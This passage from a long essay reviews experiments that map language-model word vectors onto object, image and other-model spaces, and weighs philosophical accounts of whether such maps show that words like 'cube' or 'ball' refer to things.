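The overall rate was 74.3%. Tehenan and his co-authors suggest that "in front of" is hard to isolate because it spans several tokens, but this can't explain why the single word "behind" did far worse. They report no random-direction control. Its absence matters less than usual for the three perfect scores, because a random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce "above" 100 times out of 100.

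A more serious problem is that the added vector may have made the word "above" more likely without changing where the model places the cup. An indirect question would help check for this. If the model now places the cup above the table, it should also answer "the table" when asked which object is lower.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, asked indirect questions of this kind. A typical prompt stated that the library is east of the museum and the museum is east of the station, then asked whether the station is west of the library. They tested 11 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relation. Three were spatial (east–west, north–south and ahead–behind), and the others included family trees and comparisons of age. In most settings, sufficiently large models answered reliably. They did so even when made-up three-letter strings replaced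 the names, so those answers could not have come from associations between particular names.

Qin and colleagues recorded the vectors for the stated relationships, edited them, and let the model answer from the edited version, with 50 trials per condition. In one experiment they put the same name in two different roles, such as first and last in a chain, and subtracted one vector from the other:

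δ = vector(name, last role) − vector(name, first role)

If a vector is the sum of a part for the name and a part for the role, the name cancels out and δ contains only the change of role. They then took a prompt with different names, added δ to the vector of the name that came first, and subtracted it from the vector of the name that came last. In most settings, the models answered as if the two names had exchanged places. This is strong evidence that the models use the role part of the vector, because they themselves gave the specific new answers expected from the swap.

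The exceptions were all in ordering tasks, and the examples they list appear to be exactly the three spatial ordering tasks. They suspect that the tokens after a name hold copies of its information, and that these copies, which the edit left unchanged, conflicted with the new vector. The same could happen with "ball". By layer 6, attention may already have copied the information that a ball is round into the vectors for "on" and "block", so BERT could still predict "rolled" after the edit. The researcher should therefore also try earlier layers and edit the neighbouring tokens.

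Another experiment tested whether the models give each item a position in one coordinate system or store separate links between pairs. The researchers took the prompt "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol" and replaced the vectors for the second relationship with those from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother. If Carol's vector contained her position in the whole family, the replacement would transfer her position from the other prompt, and the model would no longer treat her as Alice's granddaughter. If it contained only her link to Beth, she would remain the granddaughter. The answers generally matched the second prediction across models and kinds of relation, with some exceptions, mostly in family trees.

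This weakens the case for a three-dimensional space in language models and means that a model can use spatial information without the kind of arrangement that an affine map is used to find. The sentences Tehenan and his co-authors used each described one relation between two objects, which a single link can represent as well as coordinates can.

Finally, Qin and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the stored information that Gemma 3 27B needed to connect names with roles in the family-tree task. About 1% of the keys and values, the vectors through which attention retrieves information from earlier tokens, were enough. By editing some of them, the researchers made the model name Daisy as Beth's mother while still naming Beth as Alice's daughter. But at some stages, either this small set or all the other keys and values could support the answers alone. Removing one of the two might therefore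 leave the answers unchanged even if the model normally uses it.

All these relationships came from the prompt. But BERT would have learned in training that balls roll, and it may store such knowledge differently.

### Feeding images to a language model

A different kind of test feeds vectors from another source into the language model and has it generate text from them. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) did this with photographs. It used a single linear layer to connect image networks to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. The layer turned each picture into 2 to 196 vectors, which took the place of word vectors at GPT-J's input. Training on captioned pictures changed only this layer.

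A nearest-neighbour test only measures which word is closest. Here GPT-J had to process the projected vectors through all its layers to produce a caption, so a good caption shows that the model itself can use them.

The caption scores below are CIDEr-D, which is higher when a caption uses informative words that people also used to describe the picture. The last column gives the share of animal photographs whose caption named the right animal out of 50 kinds.

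| Image network | Trained on | Caption score | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 43.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | Pictures with category labels | 28.5 | 43% |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 18.9 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | Nothing | 5.0 | 0.4% |

BEIT is the most relevant case because it was trained without labels or captions. It scored well above the untrained network, and when the caption named the wrong animal, that animal was usually similar to the right one. After further training on category labels, BEIT's caption score rose to 45.3. As in the later studies of images and sound, labels accounted for much of the difference.

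The captions also overstate what GPT-J got from the pictures. If it recognised a beach, it could add a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text. Merullo and his co-authors call this "LM runoff". They therefore also tested a "blind" GPT-J, which saw no image, on questions about pictures. After four worked examples, the blind version answered 37.0% correctly. GPT-J answered 31.7% correctly with BEIT's vectors and 39.2% with those from NF-ResNet, which was trained with labels. BEIT's vectors made the answers worse, and even NF-ResNet's raised accuracy by only about two points.

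The linear layer may have contributed a good deal to the captions. It has about 4.2 million weights for BEIT (1,024 × 4,096) and about 12.6 million for CLIP. Training adjusted these weights according to GPT-J's errors on the captions, so the layer learned whatever inputs made GPT-J produce the right words. Those inputs need not lie near the vectors for the words, and the two spaces need not have the same arrangement for the captions to be good. The result with the untrained network shows that the layer could not do this with arbitrary image vectors. But the training captions probably mentioned most of the things in the test pictures, so this is weaker evidence than a test on held-out words would be. Gideoni and colleagues' captioning systems did far worse on concepts that were left out of the adapter's training.

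A stacking version could keep the test words out of the training. The researcher would train a linear layer to turn object vectors into inputs from which a language model names the object, then ask the model whether the object would roll. If the model answered correctly for eggs, which were left out of the layer's training, the layer would have carried over more than a list of names. The model could still link "ball" to "roll" by word association, but it would at least be using the projected vector.

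### Maps between two language models

Two language models should be easier to connect than a language model and a set of objects. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used ridge regression to fit an affine map from one model's final vectors to another's, and trained nothing else. The second model's output head, the last step, which turns a vector into next-token probabilities, then generated text from the mapped vectors.

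On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 70% and Llama 3 8B alone scored 58%. When Llama's output head read Qwen's vectors, the score was 68%, and when Qwen's head read Llama's vectors, it was 48%. In a second experiment, these two combinations scored 70% and 58%, the same as the models that supplied the vectors. Most of the ability therefore came from the model that supplied the vectors. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the generated text was much better when the two models split text into tokens in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.90.

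Gorbett and Jana then repeated the fit at other depths. Vectors from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the models scored 0%, and only the last one or two layers worked. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share the form of their output rather than their reasoning. This is reasonable for the final layers, where both models must convert their vectors into predictions about similar tokens, but less convincing for the middle ones. Their method, as described, sends the mapped vectors straight to the output head, which normally receives only vectors from the final layer, so a model's own middle-layer vectors might fail this test too. A fairer test would insert a mapped vector halfway through the second model and run the remaining layers.

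Even so, a close match between two models near the output may reflect their predictions more than their information about objects. This is another reason to be wary of the last four layers in the stacking experiment.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared how well reading and control transfer between language models. The researchers fitted a linear map between two models on neutral text and used it to carry over directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the second model's performance above chance. The transferred directions for changing the output kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. Words and stacked objects have much less in common than two language models do, so a map that identifies "flat" correctly may be an even poorer guide to what would change the model's predictions.

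## From matching spaces to claims about meaning

Whether BERT's word "ball" refers to balls depends on what reference requires, which is disputed. So even an intervention showing that BERT relies on a direction from round to flat would not settle the question.

### Why text alone might not be enough

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak:

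M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. "It's cold in here" is always about the temperature, but a speaker may intend it as a request to shut the window. Conventional meaning also connects language to something outside language, because people must be able to check it against the world.

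Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them. They argue that a model cannot learn this relation from text alone, however much text it gets, because text contains only the expressions.

To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually starts replying in place of one speaker. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker asks for advice on building a coconut catapult, it can only imitate earlier replies. It has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

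Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to requests like the one about the catapult. The story has therefore been a poor prediction of what models can write. But the argument does not depend on that prediction, because the octopus still could not pick out the coconut.

Bender and Koller's more restricted example is closer to the mapping experiments. A system trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. It then gets a photograph and a question such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller accept that the test is unfair and say this is the point, since the training data lack what the system would need to answer.

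Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. It covers the four transformers in the stacking experiment, but would need further argument to cover chatbots that also learn from pictures or human ratings. Bender and Koller also allow that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other data. The training pairs are data of that kind, so the argument does not predict that the stacking map will fail.

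### The reply from a simple linear map

Li and colleagues reply that the example with the photographs assumes a language model's vectors are unrelated to a vision model's. They argue that if the two had a similar structure, "just a simple linear mapping" would be enough to establish reference. Since they found such a similarity, they conclude that the example is misleading.

They attribute to Bender and Koller an assumption that the argument doesn't need. Bender and Koller grant that a network's vectors capture similarity of meaning, which they call a weak reflection of meaning itself. They deny that text shows which things outside language a speaker is talking about, and they could be right even if the two sets of vectors were arranged identically.

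The evidence for a partly similar structure is good, but Li and colleagues go too far in saying that the world is the only thing the two kinds of model have in common. People wrote the text, took the photographs and sorted them by noun, so both kinds of model also reflect human interests and categories.

The step from similar structure to reference is the weakest. A suitable map may exist, but somebody has to find it. Li and colleagues used matched pairs to find theirs, but the system in Bender and Koller's example has none.

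A word map would also answer only part of the question about the dogs. It links the average of many dog photographs to "dog", but it doesn't show how many dogs are in one photograph or which of them are jumping.

Li and colleagues conclude that "some level of referential semantics" emerges from training on text alone. Their results support the weaker claim that training on text produced word vectors whose arrangement partly matches that of image vectors. Labelled photographs supplied the connection between the two.

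### Who supplies the connection

The same objection applies to the stacking experiment, because Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy paired the word "cube" with cubes in their training data before they fitted the map.

Held-out words weaken this objection, since the map was fitted without the correct position of "flat". The situation is like having a street plan with no names and a list of which streets cross. Once someone labels two or three streets on the plan, a reader can work out many of the others from the list. The list contributes information, but without the first labels the reader may not know where to start.

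Philosophers distinguish inferential meaning from referential meaning along similar lines. Inferential meaning consists of a word's relations to other words, such as those expressed by "a sphere is round" and "round things roll". Referential meaning connects the word to things, which lets someone pick out the spheres on a table. According to Li and colleagues, some researchers credit language models with only inferential meaning. The octopus also has only this kind, since it may know that coconuts have hard shells without being able to recognise a coconut.

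The stacking map combines the relation between "flat" and "cube", which comes from the language model, with the relation between "cube" and cubes, which the researchers supply. A correct result for "flat" is therefore evidence of inferential meaning, though it looks like reference because the training pairs link words to objects.

A connection supplied from outside can sometimes count, since children also get help. Bender and Koller cite studies in which toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was looking at the same object as they were, but not from one speaking behind a screen. Children can then use the connection themselves, whereas in the stacking experiment it stays in the researchers' map, and fitting the map doesn't change BERT.

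### One arrangement, two matches

An old argument in philosophy suggests that the arrangement alone, without the pairs, could not settle what words refer to. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if any relation counts, any collection with the right number of things has that structure, so the claim has almost no content. Hilary Putnam later argued that one could change what the words of a language refer to and keep every true sentence true. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman when they say that a structural match is not enough for reference, because such matches are trivial to find.

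Mapping experiments are less permissive than Newman's case, since they use particular distances and not just any relation. But even distances can leave a choice. Suppose four words lie along a line, and four kinds of object lie along another line at the same positions:

| Word | Position | Objects under match A | Objects under match B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cube" | −2 | cubes (−2) | spheres (2) |
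| "prism" | −1 | prisms (−1) | eggs (1) |
| "egg" | 1 | eggs (1) | prisms (−1) |
| "sphere" | 2 | spheres (2) | cubes (−2) |

Both matches preserve every distance exactly. If the held-out word "flat" is at −1.5, match A sends it to −1.5, between the cubes and the prisms, while match B sends it to 1.5, between the eggs and the spheres. Under both matches, "flat" stays close to the words "cube" and "prism". Nothing in the two arrangements favours A over B, but a single training pair would determine which match is correct.

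The ambiguity disappears if the arrangement is lopsided. If "egg" and the eggs move from 1 to 0.5, match A still preserves every distance, but match B now pairs "cube" and "prism", which are 1 apart, with spheres and eggs, which are 1.5 apart. Anyone looking for the match that best preserves distances would choose A without being given a word-object pair.

However, the four words would fit four towns on a straight road just as well, if the towns were 0, 1, 2.5 and 4 kilometres from its start. The distances match, yet "cube" doesn't refer to a town. Once somebody has chosen the objects, an irregular arrangement can show which word goes with which object, but it cannot show that the words are about those objects.

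Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for one kind of exception, words such as "and" and "or", which may get their whole meaning from their relations to other expressions. A model that learns those relations may therefore learn everything these words mean. The exception doesn't cover "cube", which, unlike "and", names something.

### Matching without pairs

Matching two spaces without any pairs would answer the objection that the experimenter supplies the connection much better. Li and colleagues tried several algorithms that do this for the vocabularies of two languages, but all of them failed to match images with words. When they started the algorithms from the map they had fitted with pairs, with noise added, the algorithms recovered the good map as long as the noise was not too great. Li and colleagues infer that enough random starting points might work. This inference is plausible, but the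 experiment shows only that a good solution is stable once found, not that anyone could find it without pairs or recognise it.

The method works far better between two text models. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, aligned sentence encoders, which turn whole sentences into vectors. Dar took 60,000 texts from a collection of questions, set aside 8,192 for testing, and gave half of the rest to one encoder and half to the other, so that no sentence appeared in both halves. The procedure groups each encoder's vectors into clusters and then looks for the pairing of clusters, π, that maximises

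Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

Here Sᴬ(i, j) is the similarity of clusters i and j in the first space, and Sᴮ is the same for their proposed partners in the second. The total is highest when clusters that are close in one space have partners that are close in the other. The procedure then represents every sentence by its similarities to the matched clusters, and uses these similarities to pair each sentence in the first space with an average of similar ones in the second. It fits a rotation to these provisional pairs and improves it over many rounds. In tests between the encoders Granite and GTR, the nearest vector belonged to the right sentence 99% of the time.

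This shows that real vector spaces can be irregular enough for their arrangement alone to determine the match. But it isn't evidence about reference, because both encoders learned from text and processed questions from the same collection. Bender and Koller anticipated a similar case, a translation system that learns from unpaired text in two languages. They write that if such a system became as accurate as one trained on translations, it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

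They could not so easily say this about pictures. Schnaus and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could match small sets of images and words without being given any pairs. Such a system would have worked out which photographs go with "dog" from unconnected text and photographs, which is part of what Bender and Koller said no such system could do. Blind matching is therefore the most direct challenge to their example. The challenge is limited for now, because a few categories can be matched by their broad arrangement, and Koepke and colleagues found that images and text agree mostly at that broad level. The researchers also still choose which set of images to match with which set of words.

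The stacking experiment shows that a blind match might need very little information. Its seven training types are four flat shapes and three round ones. If the names of the shapes also fell into a group of four and a group of three, an algorithm could match the groups by counting, without any information about flatness. With one more round shape, the groups would be equal in size, and counting would no longer be enough to match them. Even with the original seven, matching the groups would still leave 4! × 3! = 144 ways to pair individual names with shapes.

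### Reference from causes and function

If structure is not enough, something else must connect a word to a thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state refers only if it carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain. The state must also have a history of selection, meaning that evolution, learning or training kept it because carrying that information was useful.

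The appeal to history is meant to explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. Some neurons in the visual system, however, evolved to detect edges. If they fire when there is no edge, they have failed at what they evolved to do, and so they misrepresent the scene.

Language models can meet the first requirement through text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because other people passed the word on to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on human writing is another link in this chain.

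For the second requirement, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In one common method, people rank the model's answers partly by truthfulness, and training then favours internal states that help produce highly ranked answers. The truth of a factual answer depends on the world, not only on other words, so these states acquire the function of tracking the world.

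One weakness of this argument is that people can only reward answers they believe to be true, so training may also select states that help the model sound convincing. In a comment on the authors' summary of the paper, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide the right behaviour, so the two requirements may be too weak. Coelho Mollo and Millière can partly accept this, because they do not claim that a system capable of reference also has understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but considers the problem unsolved.

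BERT and the other three transformers in the stacking experiment had no such fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough for reference in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where tracking the position helps a model predict the next move. Descriptions of stacked blocks follow much looser rules. So on this view, it is doubtful that the four models achieve reference, however well the map works.

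### Why a body is not the answer

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a thought experiment against the idea that the stacking experiment solves the problem by bringing in an agent that handles objects. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network's words would be richly linked to sights and movements. But it would still be learning from records of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model does, so those links alone would not make its words refer to things.

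They also discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. They contrast this with an agent in a virtual room that learned the names of unfamiliar objects and got rewards for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". They think this agent's words do refer, at least to things in its virtual world, because success depended on choosing the right object.

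The stacking experiment is more like SayCan. Its agent learned nothing from its attempts. The object network did learn from the records, and its training rewarded it for telling the types apart, so its vectors may have the function of tracking types of simulated object. But the language models were not part of that training, and fitting a map afterwards does not change how their vectors were learned.

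### Reference inherited from human language

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) puts more weight on the language that models learn from. Rhee starts from an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models receive words people have long used to refer to things, not bare strings of characters. A person who has only read about Napoleon can still refer to him, because the name goes back through a chain of speakers to the man. If that chain is enough for people to refer to him, a model's use of "Napoleon" may refer to him too.

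Rhee accepts the argument but thinks it leaves out how a model uses this inheritance. The word "Paris" can bring to mind the capital of France, the home of the Louvre or a town in Texas. Competent speakers can tell these apart, correct mistakes about them and keep to the right one through a conversation. Rhee calls this organised pattern of use a referential profile. Text contains traces of such profiles, and Rhee suggests that training turns these traces into numerical relations that the surrounding words can activate. Any resulting reference would be derivative, because it would depend on people who have dealt with the world directly.

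Rhee gives little weight to internal features that merely correlate with a topic and more to evidence from interventions. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but weaker evidence of reference, since Bender and Koller could reply that the feature only makes some words lead to others. On Rhee's account, a history of human use connects those words to the actual bridge, and the intervention doesn't test that connection.

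### What a successful map would count for

Suppose the stacking map placed many held-out words correctly and clearly beat static vectors. The accounts above would treat this result differently:

| Account | What reference needs | What the successful map would add |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Training data that connect words to things or intents | Nothing about the language model, because the pairs supply the connection |
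| Li and colleagues | A structure like that of perception, and a simple map | Direct support |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information about the thing, and a history of selection for carrying it | Some support for the information, none for the history |
| Mandelkern and Linzen, as Rhee describes them | Words with the right history of human use | Nothing either way |
| Rhee | That history, and an internal organisation that context can activate | Weak evidence of the organisation |

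The map is strong evidence of reference only on Li and colleagues' account, which is also the account most vulnerable to the example of the towns. On the other accounts, the map is useful mainly for what it shows about the information in the vectors.

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy use "grounding" to mean the mapping itself. When they report that they grounded "flat", they mean that they mapped its vectors into the object space, which links the word to records of simulated objects. Their method supports this modest claim, though better for some words and models than for others.

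The experiment gives little direct support to Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy's more tentative suggestion about communicative intents, because it contains no speaker with an intent. At most, the map connects "cube" to the things the word applies to, which is part of its conventional meaning. The map could not show whether "Can you stack the cube?" is a request or a question about someone's ability. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT, which wrote their sentences, learned only from text, so the sentences may reflect little more about objects than which words occur together. They propose testing the approach on an agent that has to solve problems while it acts, which would at least show whether the links are useful.

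### What a failed map would show

A failed map is weak evidence too, because the information may be present in a form that the map cannot use. Suppose the vectors for "cube", "sphere" and "prism" lie at −1, 0 and 1 along a line. An affine map preserves midpoints, so it must send "sphere" to the point halfway between "cube" and "prism". It cannot send "cube" and "prism" to a region for flat-sided shapes and "sphere" to a separate region for round ones. Squaring the positions would solve the problem, giving 1, 0 and 1, but an affine map cannot square its inputs. With hundreds of dimensions, a map can usually still fit its training pairs, but it may then misplace held-out words. Li and colleagues leave open whether some groups of concepts are impossible to align linearly.

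The information may also be in another layer, as it was with DeBERTa, or in one of the many dimensions that a map fitted on about fifty pairs does not use.

Sometimes a word maps poorly because of the object space. For "stable" and "unstable", which depend on the situation as well as the object, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy suggest collecting data from harder balancing tasks. They also note that stacking doesn't capture concavity or directedness. If "hollow" mapped to a meaningless place, it would probably be because no object in the simulation ever went inside another.

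Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that language models have partly "alien" contents, which track real features of the world but do not line up with human concepts. For example, a model could reliably distinguish things that roll away from things that stay put, and group a cylinder with the spheres or the cubes depending on the verb in the sentence. A test that assigns "cylinder" one fixed place would count this as an error.

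A failed test shows even less about reference. People can refer to uranium even if they know almost nothing about it or are quite wrong about how it behaves. If reference depends on a history of use, a model's words could refer to objects even if its vectors were arranged nothing like the objects.

Comparing models can rule out some of these explanations. RoBERTa failed on "flat" and "round" before the hint, while ALBERT did well with the same sentences and object space, so the object space cannot be the whole reason RoBERTa failed. The failure could still be due to the choice of layers, a nonlinear encoding or the small number of pairs. The researchers could check whether the choice of layers matters by refitting the map at each of RoBERTa's layers.
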